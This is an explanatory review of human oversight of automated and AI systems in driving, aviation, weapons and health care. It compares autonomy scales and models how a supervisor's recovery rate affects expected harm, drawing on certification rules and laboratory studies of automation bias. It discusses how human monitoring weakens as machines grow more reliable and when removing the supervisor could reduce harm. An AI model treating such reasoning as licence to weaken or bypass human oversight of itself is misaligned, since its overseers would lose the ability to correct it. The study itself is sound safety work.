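# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight in aviation, driving, defence and health care: how the level of autonomy changes the harm when systems fail

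## Human in, on and out of the loop: definitions and autonomy levels

Human oversight of automation means that a machine senses, decides or acts by itself while at least one person supervises it and has the authority to change what it does. Aircraft, cars, weapons and hospital software all operate under some version of this oversight. People in those fields describe the versions by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a controller measures the state of the world, acts on it and measures again. A human in the loop must contribute, for example by approving, before the system can act. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by default, and can stop or change what it does. A human out of the loop cannot intervene in time to affect the action. The three can look much alike from outside until the automation fails.

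For example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary car 120 metres ahead. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², stopping takes v²/2a = 900/14, or about 64 metres. That leaves 56 metres, a little under 1.9 seconds, before the brakes must come on. In an in-the-loop design, the computer recommends braking and waits for the driver to press a button. If the driver does nothing, the car hits the obstacle at full speed, even though the recommendation was correct. In an on-the-loop design, the computer brakes unless the driver overrides it, so the car stops safely if the driver does nothing. In an out-of-the-loop design, the car brakes in the last fraction of a second, too late for anyone to intervene, so the driver's inaction makes no difference.

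If faulty sensors report an obstacle that does not exist, an in-the-loop car keeps going unless the driver approves braking. An on-the-loop car brakes hard in moving traffic unless the driver cancels the braking, and an out-of-the-loop car brakes hard whatever the driver wants. If the sensors miss a real obstacle, a driver who does nothing crashes in all three cars. Requiring approval therefore guards against wrong actions but delays right ones, and it does not protect against hazards the sensors miss.

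*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the vocabulary to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Usage still varies. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024), by the NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi, reserves "in the loop" for direct control, such as driving a manual car through rush-hour traffic. Barshi considers people out of the loop if they lack either control of the machine or feedback on how it is doing. One of his examples is an airline dispatcher who receives a flight plan from an opaque optimisation program. If the aircraft cannot leave until the dispatcher releases the plan, the dispatcher is in the loop by the definition above but out of it by Barshi's.

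*Humanwashing* (2026) explains the clash by distinguishing a control loop from an information loop. A control loop runs from sensor to controller to actuator and back to the sensor. A person in an information loop is only kept informed, as when a colleague keeps them "in the loop". A person can have control without information (the dispatcher) or information without control (a passenger watching the road), and safety usually requires both.

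### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define human control over a decision process by what would happen without the person. A human is in the loop if the process cannot effectively produce an output without that human's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the human can intervene to prevent, modify or override the output or the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare the person to a switch. The default is the chain of events that unfolds when nobody outside the process intervenes.

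The definitions suggest checking what the system does when the person doesn't respond. If an approval request expires and the system takes no action, the person is in the loop, whereas if it goes ahead, the person is on the loop. The screen, button and countdown may be identical in both cases.

A routine sign-off passes this test as a gate. A pharmacist who clicks "approve" on every computer-generated prescription without reading it is still causally necessary, because no prescription leaves without the click, but has not checked any of them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts the taxonomy, concludes that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight. That seems right for errors in the prescriptions, but the gate still stops prescriptions from going out while the pharmacist is away from the desk.

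By contrast, a supervisor who watches a correct output pass without intervening makes no causal difference to it, but would have stopped a defective one. Baum and Laux regard this readiness to intervene as a large part of effective oversight. Once the supervisor steps in, the outcome depends on them just as it would on a gatekeeper. The roles still differ across the full set of outputs, because the gatekeeper is necessary for every output and the supervisor only for those that an intervention has shaped.

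On-the-loop control takes three forms, which differ in timing. In the real-time form, which Baum and Laux call synchronous, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene at once. In the delayed or asynchronous form, a person reviews logs or audits afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future. In the anticipatory form, a person sets limits before the system operates, sees how it behaves and revises the limits. If nobody can revisit a choice during the system's life, Baum and Laux count it as design, not oversight. Only real-time control lets a person step in while a failure is happening. A hospital that audits its alarm software every month may protect future patients, but the audit cannot help a patient whose alarm has already failed to sound.

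Control is real-time rather than delayed if a person can step in before the output takes effect, however long that takes. Baum and Laux therefore classify decisions "released only after batch review" as real-time control with some latency. This example doesn't fit well with their own definitions. If nothing leaves the batch until a reviewer releases it, the decisions need the reviewer's approval to take effect. The arrangement is on-the-loop control only if the batch goes out at a set time whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

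A person's causal position also doesn't determine how independently that person thinks. Baum and Laux call the relation between human and machine complementary when the human could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. An example is a radiologist who reads a mammogram on which software has flagged suspicious areas and also weighs the patient's history. They call the relation hybrid when the judgement could not have had the same content without the machine, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. Their most troubling case is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. The clinician can switch the system off, but long use of it has reshaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger, so the clinician may well overlook the same patients as the software.

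### Ten levels, four stages and one break

Older scales rank automation by how much authority the machine holds. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known one while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Their original table ran to three pages, and later writers mostly use a condensed version:

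1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
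9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether it informs the person.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6, one of nine on the scale, changes the person's role in kind. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. If an operator turns away to answer a telephone, a suggestion at level 5 stays on the screen and nothing happens, while the same suggestion at level 6 takes effect when the countdown ends. The distraction therefore does harm at level 6 if the suggestion is wrong, and at level 5 if it is right and urgent.

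The person's ability to stop the system does not disappear at any single level. From level 7 upward, the levels differ mostly in how much the person learns after the system has acted. That may be enough for a continuing action, such as holding an altitude, because a pilot who learns of it can still reverse it, but it doesn't help with a missile launch, which can't be reversed. The length of the veto window also matters, because a person who has only half a second to veto an action at level 6 is in practice out of the loop, even if the design documents say they can stop it.

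A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide a task into four stages, each of which can have a different level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In the braking example, radar acquires the distance, software computes the time to collision, a rule selects braking, and an actuator applies the brakes. A collision warning automates the first two stages and leaves the driver to decide and brake. Emergency braking automates all four. The degree of automation depends on how far through these stages the machine goes and how much authority it has at each.

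Both models describe designs, but human-factors researchers disagree about whether they also predict what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their colleague Kaber, share his doubt that models based on human information processing describe how operators behave in complex systems, and his frustration at the gap between predictions and real-life observations. A designer can place a system at level 6 with some confidence, but would have to measure how often its users veto in time.

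### The scales used in each sector

Driving has the most widely used sector scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard usually called J3016, defines six levels. They depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of steering, controlling speed and responding to the road, and on who provides the fallback when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Those limits form the operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature should work, such as dense freeway traffic or a mapped city centre.

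| SAE level | What the feature does | Who monitors the road | Who is the fallback | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing sustained | Driver | Driver | Gate |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver | Gate for one, switch for the other |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver | Switch |
| 3, conditional | Drives, within its operational design domain | System | User who stands ready to take over | Switch, on request |
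| 4, high | Drives and provides its own fallback, within its operational design domain | System | System | Neither |
| 5, full | As level 4, wherever a human driver could manage | System | System | Neither |

At level 3, the user may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume control. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, a glossary entry that follows the standard, explains that a system that can drive within its domain may still lack the ability to handle every failure or exit from it. If the user does not respond, the car may have a last resort. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, gives the example of stopping in the lane. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop at the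 roadside, without help. SAE International's *Automated driving* (2014), a summary of the standard's first edition, describes such a system as coping "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately to a request to intervene".

The J3016 standard's main dividing line is between levels 2 and 3, and it separates cars that need a driver's constant attention from cars that do not. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the chair of the J3016 committee spoke of drawing "a very bright line" there and rejected marketing terms such as "Level 2-Plus". The causal change, from gate to switch, comes earlier, at levels 1 and 2, where the car starts to brake or steer by default. At level 2, therefore, the machine acts unprompted and the human must catch every mistake, including silent failures, which the automation neither detects nor signals.

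The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale specifically for AI systems in aviation. Under Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, a level 1 system can improve what the user perceives (1A) or support the choice of an action (1B), but the user makes every decision and performs every action. A level 2 system can select and carry out actions automatically while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. EASA splits this level into cooperation (2A), where the system helps with the user's goal, and collaboration (2B), where the two share a goal and reassign tasks as they go. At level 3 the system has full authority, with a human monitoring remotely (3A) or with no human involvement (3B). A summary that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific regulators adds a level 0 for background analysis with no link to any decision.

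In this scheme, a system's level of authority is separate from how dangerous its failure would be. A level 1 system could still give a pilot wrong information at a critical moment, so Issue 02 also limits where machine learning may be used. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept no AI components that need either of the two highest development assurance levels, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure would have the worst consequences.

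The rules for level 3 are still in draft. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June. It covers operations where the user is remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the draft, describes two substitutes for a human monitor: "remote oversight", where a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and "delegated oversight", where a separate automated system monitors the operation. If that account is accurate, remote oversight has the same weakness as SAE level 3, because a person who waits for an alert will not catch a silent failure. The formal rulemaking is further behind, with EASA publishing its proposal NPA 2025-07 in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, that proposal prepares the industry for requirements at levels 1 and 2, and a second will add the framework to the rules of each aviation domain.

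EASA also uses "operational design domain" more narrowly than the car industry, whose meaning is the one most people intend. EASA calls the conditions for a whole system the "operational domain", and uses "operational design domain" for a more detailed description of the conditions for the machine-learning component within it. That description governs the choice of training data.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 made three categories standard in weapons policy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can halt it. A fully autonomous weapon does so with no operator able to intervene. The first category includes some homing missiles that nobody can recall after launch, so the operator controls the choice of target but is out of the loop during the flight. National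 law can fix a system's level of autonomy regardless of the technology. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, most participants expected today's in-the-loop practice to move towards on-the-loop supervision. The exception was a defence surveillance project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

Medicine has no single scale as widely accepted as J3016 is for driving, but three categories recur. Assistive software marks a scan or suggests a diagnosis, and a clinician makes the finding. Triage software reorders the queue so that urgent cases, such as suspected strokes, come first. A radiologist still has to make each diagnosis, but the queue changes unless the radiologist intervenes. Autonomous software issues a result that no clinician has checked, as some programs do when they screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye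 disease. If such a program raises a false alarm, the patient sees a specialist, who must approve any treatment, but if it misses a case, the patient goes home without a further check.

Set side by side, the four scales cross from gate to switch to neither at these points:

| Person's role | Driving (SAE) | Aviation AI (EASA) | Weapons | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Level 0, and the driver's share of level 1 | Level 1, and level 2 where the user decides | Semi-autonomous, for the choice of target | Assistive, and triage for the diagnosis |
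| Switch, while watching | The automated share of level 1, and level 2 | Level 2 where the system decides | Supervised autonomous | Triage, for the order of the queue |
| Switch, after a request or alert | Level 3 | Level 3A, if the user acts only on alerts | No separate category | No separate category |
| Neither | Levels 4 and 5 | Level 3B | Autonomous without supervision | Autonomous, for the result itself |

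The rows group systems only by causal role. A supervised weapon and a level 2 car share a row, even though the weapon's operator may have seconds to prevent a death and the car's driver usually completes the trip without incident.

### Several arrangements in one vehicle

SAE International assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, so the level can change during a trip. For example, a driver might steer to the freeway (level 0), switch on a traffic-jam feature that does all the driving in dense traffic (level 3), take over when the traffic clears, and at the destination get out and send the car to find a parking space (level 4).

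A single vehicle can also combine several of these arrangements at the same time. Baum and Laux describe one that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, reroutes around congestion unless the driver objects, and performs emergency braking too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is a gate for lane changes, a switch for routing, and out of the loop for emergency braking. If the driver can adjust how sensitive the braking is, the driver also has anticipatory control over it. SAE International leaves emergency braking off its scale because the feature intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role, so a level 0 car can contain a function that acts with no human in the loop.

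The two schemes also assign roles differently. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* notes that J3016 treats driver, passenger and fallback-ready user as mutually exclusive at any given time, whereas Baum and Laux let one person hold several roles at once. J3016 assigns a person one role in the driving task as a whole, while Baum and Laux's causal taxonomy assigns a role for each decision. Assigning roles by decision is more useful after a crash, when the question is whether anyone could have changed a particular action.

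### What a label leaves open

None of these labels means that the person can do the job. SAE International defines "role" as what a design expects of someone, "not necessarily" what that person does, so a driver who neglects to watch the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. Baum and Laux, by contrast, define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They interpret Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring this, but concede that there is no agreed measure of "substantially". EASA tells regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that they should ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

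Barshi illustrates the gap with a coffee maker. Anyone can leave one to brew overnight, but supervising it would require a display of its current state and a person who knows the sequence of states, when each change is due and how the machine might fail. Airliners have such a display, the flight mode annunciator, and airlines spend heavily on training pilots to follow it. Barshi also mentions Tesla drivers who have slept while adaptive cruise control kept their distance and lane centring followed the curves. Under SAE International's definitions, each of them was still the driver, responsible for supervising a level 2 feature, but Barshi counts them as out of the loop.

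## How supervision changes expected harm: the theory

A supervisor with the authority to intervene may be unable to do it well because of the automation itself. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, mostly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. In her account, designers who consider operators unreliable and want to remove them automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the rest. In practice, the operators must watch the automation and take over when it fails, including when the designers' own mistakes cause the failure.

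Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and the output swings around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, an expert can become a novice again and struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

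They also need to know how the plant behaves in general and what it is doing now. People retrieve general knowledge well only if they use it often. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

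Operators can't be relied on to stay attentive. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch a display for only about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer is used because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, even a perfectly attentive operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

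Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. She supported each step of her argument with scattered studies and did not measure how far performance falls. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley restated the argument as the "automation conundrum". She argued that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators lose situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next) and become less likely to take over successfully. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley defines "more automation" as any increase in the number of functions, the time in use, the level of authority or the length of the task sequence. The conundrum does not specify how much the chance of a successful takeover falls as automation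 increases, so it cannot show by itself whether a more autonomous and reliable machine makes the whole system safer.

### A simple model

The following formula is an illustration and does not come from fitted data:

Expected harm per hour = λ[(1 − r)U + rC] + μK

Here λ is the number of machine failures per hour, and r, the recovery probability, is the share of those failures that the supervisor corrects in time. A failure does harm U if nobody corrects it and a smaller harm C if someone does. People can also cause harm while the machine is working properly, by overriding or delaying a correct action. This happens at rate μ and does harm K each time.

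This example leaves out C and μ for now. Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 hours and its supervisor corrects nine failures in ten, so an uncorrected failure occurs once in 100,000 hours. A newer machine fails only once in 100,000 hours, but its supervisor is out of practice and corrects half of the failures, so an uncorrected failure occurs once in 200,000 hours. The tenfold drop in machine failures has only halved the rate of uncorrected ones. If each uncorrected failure also does twice as much harm, expected harm is unchanged.

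Harm per failure could double if, for example, operators trust the better machine at higher speeds or in worse weather. After a Washington subway train hit another in 2009 and killed nine people, an article in Communications of the ACM described an "automation paradox" in which accidents become less likely but failures are often more severe. Endsley cites a similar idea, Christopher Wickens's "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can make outcomes worse when something unusual happens. A meta-analysis of experiments on the degree of automation supports that pattern.

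More generally, a tenfold gain in reliability reduces expected harm only if the product of U and the uncorrected share of failures, 1 − r, rises less than tenfold. If U stays the same, the higher r is to begin with, the smaller the drop that cancels the gain. A supervisor who starts at r = 0.9 would have to stop correcting failures altogether, while one who starts at r = 0.99 would only have to slip to 0.9.

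Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive a similar product: the probability of a failure, times the probability that it leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the severity of that harm. They assume that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, and that harm occurs only after a machine failure. These assumptions exclude μK, so more supervision costs money in their model but never causes an accident.

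Their worked case is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 before staff halted it. They calculate that requiring human approval of abnormal orders, along with a switch to halt trading within five minutes, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. This figure rests on an assumed 15% chance that the failure would still have led to harm, so it demonstrates the method but is weak evidence of how well supervision works. The case does show how much U depends on speed, since the firm lost almost $10 million a minute, assuming a steady rate, until staff stopped the program.

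### When removing the person is safer

Without a supervisor, r and μ are both zero and expected harm is λU. Removing the person is therefore safer if μK is greater than λr(U − C), that is, if supervisors do more harm by intervening wrongly than they prevent by correcting failures. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that U is 100, C is 1 and K is 20, and that a supervisor intervenes harmfully once in 10,000 hours. Expected harm per million hours is then:

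| | Older machine (one failure in 10,000 hours, r = 0.9) | Newer machine (one failure in 100,000 hours, r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| With a supervisor | 3,090 | 2,505 |
| Without a supervisor | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The same supervisor cuts the harm by more than two-thirds with the older machine but more than doubles it with the newer one. These inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the supervisor made harmful interventions with the newer machine less than about once in 40,000 hours, keeping the supervisor would be safer.

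Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion of this type for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It depends on how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, the benefit of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The prior matters because a supervisor of a very reliable machine has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a failure.

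The time available to respond can determine whether to rely on a human operator, even without an estimate of μ. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was usable if a process could run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

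Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, go further and argue that designers should skip most intermediate levels of automation. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, a person should keep control of a task until automation can do all of it with perfect reliability. They make exceptions for narrow functions that need little conscious thought or exceed human limits, such as stability control in cars. Until full automation is ready, they would use its sensors to inform drivers, for example by telling them how quickly they are closing on the car ahead.

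The model supports Young and Stanton's worry about intermediate levels but not their demand for perfection. The newer machine in the table is safest alone, even though it fails once in 100,000 hours. Young and Stanton acknowledge the case for early adoption, citing estimates that automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. But they say these estimates may not account for the human-factors problems that automation brings.

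The table is biased towards removing people because it assumes that the machine fails equally often with and without them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability, and calls it an asset that the usual engineering solutions depend on. For example, an operator who hears an odd noise and slows the machine down may prevent a failure without the logs showing it. If so, removing the operator would raise λ above its recorded value.

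### Why r falls as the machine improves

The recovery probability can depend on how often a person has to respond. A supervisor on duty for 2,000 hours a year would meet a failure of the older machine about every five years on average, but a failure of the newer one only every fifty years, which is longer than a career. Young and Stanton quote the human-factors researcher Peter Hancock as saying that people who rarely have to respond "will rarely respond when required". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* likewise says that oversight "degrades the overseer".

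The failures that remain may also be harder to catch. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large for the controls to handle. The operator then takes over a machine that is already far from normal. She therefore wanted automation to fail obviously, rather than degrade gracefully as a person might.

Supervisors can't reliably make up for this by trying harder when they feel less alert, because they judge their own awareness badly. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very weak correlation between people's ratings of their situation awareness and objective measures of it. Staging more failures on the real system would give supervisors practice, but Bainbridge thought it would also destroy their trust in the machine. She preferred short periods of manual control in each shift, or simulators, although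 unforeseen faults can't be simulated. A fall in λ tends to lower r, but r also depends on training, displays and the time available.

### When human and machine fail together

The r in the formula has to be the person's success rate on the cases where the machine has failed, which may be much lower than their overall success rate. If software misses 10% of tumours and a radiologist working alone also misses 10%, the two together should miss 1%, provided their misses are independent. But if both tend to miss the same faint tumours, together they could miss as many as 10%.

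Sometimes the person and the machine fail together because they rely on the same evidence, as when fog hides a pedestrian from both camera and driver. The machine can also influence the person directly. Endsley describes how people anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then look for evidence to confirm or reject it, so that its bias compounds their own. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model focused on one task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise have reported, and that an operator who trusts the model is then less likely to notice the omission. The paper likens this to two attention gates in series and regards their combined effect as the true risk.

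The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on certifying airliners, treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of common causes include a sensor that feeds several systems. By the same logic, a pilot who reads the same faulty sensor as the autopilot is not a separate safeguard.

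Copies of one machine can also fail together, whereas human drivers make many mistakes but rarely the same one at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars fails independently once in 10,000 hours. The fleet then has one failure every ten hours on average, which twenty remote staff could handle easily. Now suppose instead that a shared software fault strikes once in 10,000 hours and affects every car. The average rate per car is the same, but 1,000 cars fail at once and most of them must wait for help. Recovery therefore drops, and harm per failure rises as stopped cars block each other and emergency vehicles. Fleet-wide stoppages of driverless taxis have shown that this danger is real.

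### Absence at a gate and at a switch

When the supervisor is absent, a gate blocks every action, and the harm from the delay is part of μK. A switch lets every action through, so r is zero until the supervisor returns.

Suppose a fraction q of the system's proposed actions are wrong. A wrong action does harm E, and failing to take a right one does harm D. When no supervisor is present, the average harm per proposal is (1 − q)D at a gate and qE at a switch. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the gate is then safer only if a wrong action does more than 999 times as much harm as failing to take a right one. A strike on a distant target that can wait may meet that condition. A ship's defence against incoming missiles probably does not, because failing to intercept a missile could sink the ship.

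The calculation assumes that the person is really absent. A gatekeeper who approves everything without reading it, like the pharmacist, lets errors through just as an unattended switch would.

### How engineering standards price the person in

Designers must estimate how people will respond before any customer has used the product. For cars, they follow ISO 26262, *Road vehicles*, a functional-safety standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series production. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (how well drivers or other road users could avoid the harm). They combine these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* gives the radio as an example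 of A and steering as an example of D.

The driver affects the calculation through controllability. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, moving from the worst controllability class, C3, to the next, C2, lowers the requirement from ASIL D to ASIL C. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the standard defines C2 as a hazard that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid. That amounts to assuming an r of at least 0.9. If r fell to 0.5, as with the newer machine above, the hazard would no longer qualify for C2 and the same fault would need a stricter rating.

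The evidence behind such a rating can be thin. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), from the website of the motor maker Protean Electric, identifies controllability as the critical factor in the ASIL but finds it unclear how engineers should build the evidence for it. Automation makes this harder. A driver who is steering by hand feels a steering fault immediately, but one who has let the car steer for an hour may notice it only when the car leaves the lane. A controllability rating based on the first driver would overstate the second driver's ability to control the car. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has sponsored an assessment of automated lane centring that follows the standard's concept phase.

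Airliner certification works with explicit probabilities. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a limit for each:

| Class | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work or smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
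| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each condition separately, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. There is also a separate requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

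The FAA is equally wary of silent failures, which it calls latent. Designers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical. Where they can't, one accepted approach is to keep the failure rate, multiplied by the time the fault could go unnoticed, at or below one in 1,000.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew mistakes. Manufacturers must instead verify that the crew will receive and recognise the warning, and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. They consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests in complex situations. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly, which means r = 1 in the model.

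Assuming that crews always correct a failure can greatly understate the risk, even if they nearly always do. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and would destroy the aircraft, but counts as major because the crew can correct it. If crews fail to correct it once in 100 attempts, the aircraft is lost once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times as often as the catastrophic limit allows. To meet that limit, crews would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The FAA does ask manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and says that crew action should not replace sound design. Its 2024 revision also carries out an instruction from Congress to document pilot response times more clearly. Congress gave that instruction after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

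## Laboratory experiments on people supervising automation

Real failures are too rare and too varied to show clearly how a system's design affects the probability of recovery. In a laboratory, experimenters can choose when the automation fails and give different groups different amounts of it. Volunteers typically learn to run a simulated process, such as a life-support system or a sector of airspace. Some run it by hand, while automation does a small or large part of the work for the others. The automation works correctly until people are used to it, then fails without warning. The experimenters compare the groups' routine performance, performance after the failure, workload and situation awareness.

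If the automation shuts down, people know at once that they have to take over, and the experiment tests whether they still can. If the automation keeps running but gives wrong advice, they first have to notice the failure.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied how people perform after automation shuts down, which they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Volunteers did a planning task with an expert system and then without it. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, people took longer to decide after losing the system. The slowdown was greatest in a group whose system carried out its own choice once the person agreed. These people were in the loop in the causal sense, because they had approved every action, but they still had trouble taking over.

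### Three aids for a life-support system

Manzey and colleagues tested both types of failure on 56 engineering students, who operated a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran automatically until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with at least six faults in each.

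One group of 14 students worked manually throughout. The other three groups, also 14 each, had an aid in the second, third and fourth blocks. The diagnosis aid named the fault. The advisory aid also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the acting aid carried out those steps once the student confirmed. Each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block. The students had no aid in the fifth block.

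| Aid | Time to order the correct repair | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Manual control afterwards, compared with the first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 | Better |
| Advisory | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 | Better |
| Acting | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse |

Students with an aid diagnosed almost every ordinary fault correctly, compared with about 91% in the manual group. But on the fault that the aids misdiagnosed, 13 of the 14 students in the manual group found the right answer, compared with 24 of the 42 aided students. The aided students' recovery probability was therefore 0.57, even though the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis. All three aids needed a student's approval or action before anything happened, so the student was a gate in each case, but wrong diagnoses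 often got through.

The degree of automation made no significant difference to these errors, although a moderate difference could go undetected with groups of 14. It did affect manual skill. Unlike the other groups, students with the aid that acted for them, who had not practised controlling the system, did not improve. They could still diagnose faults as well as the other groups.

Following wrong advice in this way is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence. This can occur without laziness, as 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that people were looking at the readings without taking them in. A second experiment supported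 this. Four of five students who checked everything and still followed wrong advice could not correctly report what they had just looked at.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

Experiments of this size often disagree. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier one, using much the same life-support task, in which the most automated aid acted unless the operator vetoed it. Operators with this aid did better after a complete failure than those who received only advice, and they spent longer checking the diagnoses. However, the veto aid had a fixed waiting time, so they may have checked more simply because they had time to fill.

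A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments to look for a general pattern. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They expected a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance when automation fails, which Wickens calls the "lumberjack effect".

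The analysts first ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation. Manual work had rank 0. A system ranked above another if it had more authority at the same stage, reached a later stage, or both. The scheme can't rank a system with high authority at an early stage against one with low authority at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison. The analysts then ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied unless their difference was statistically significant.

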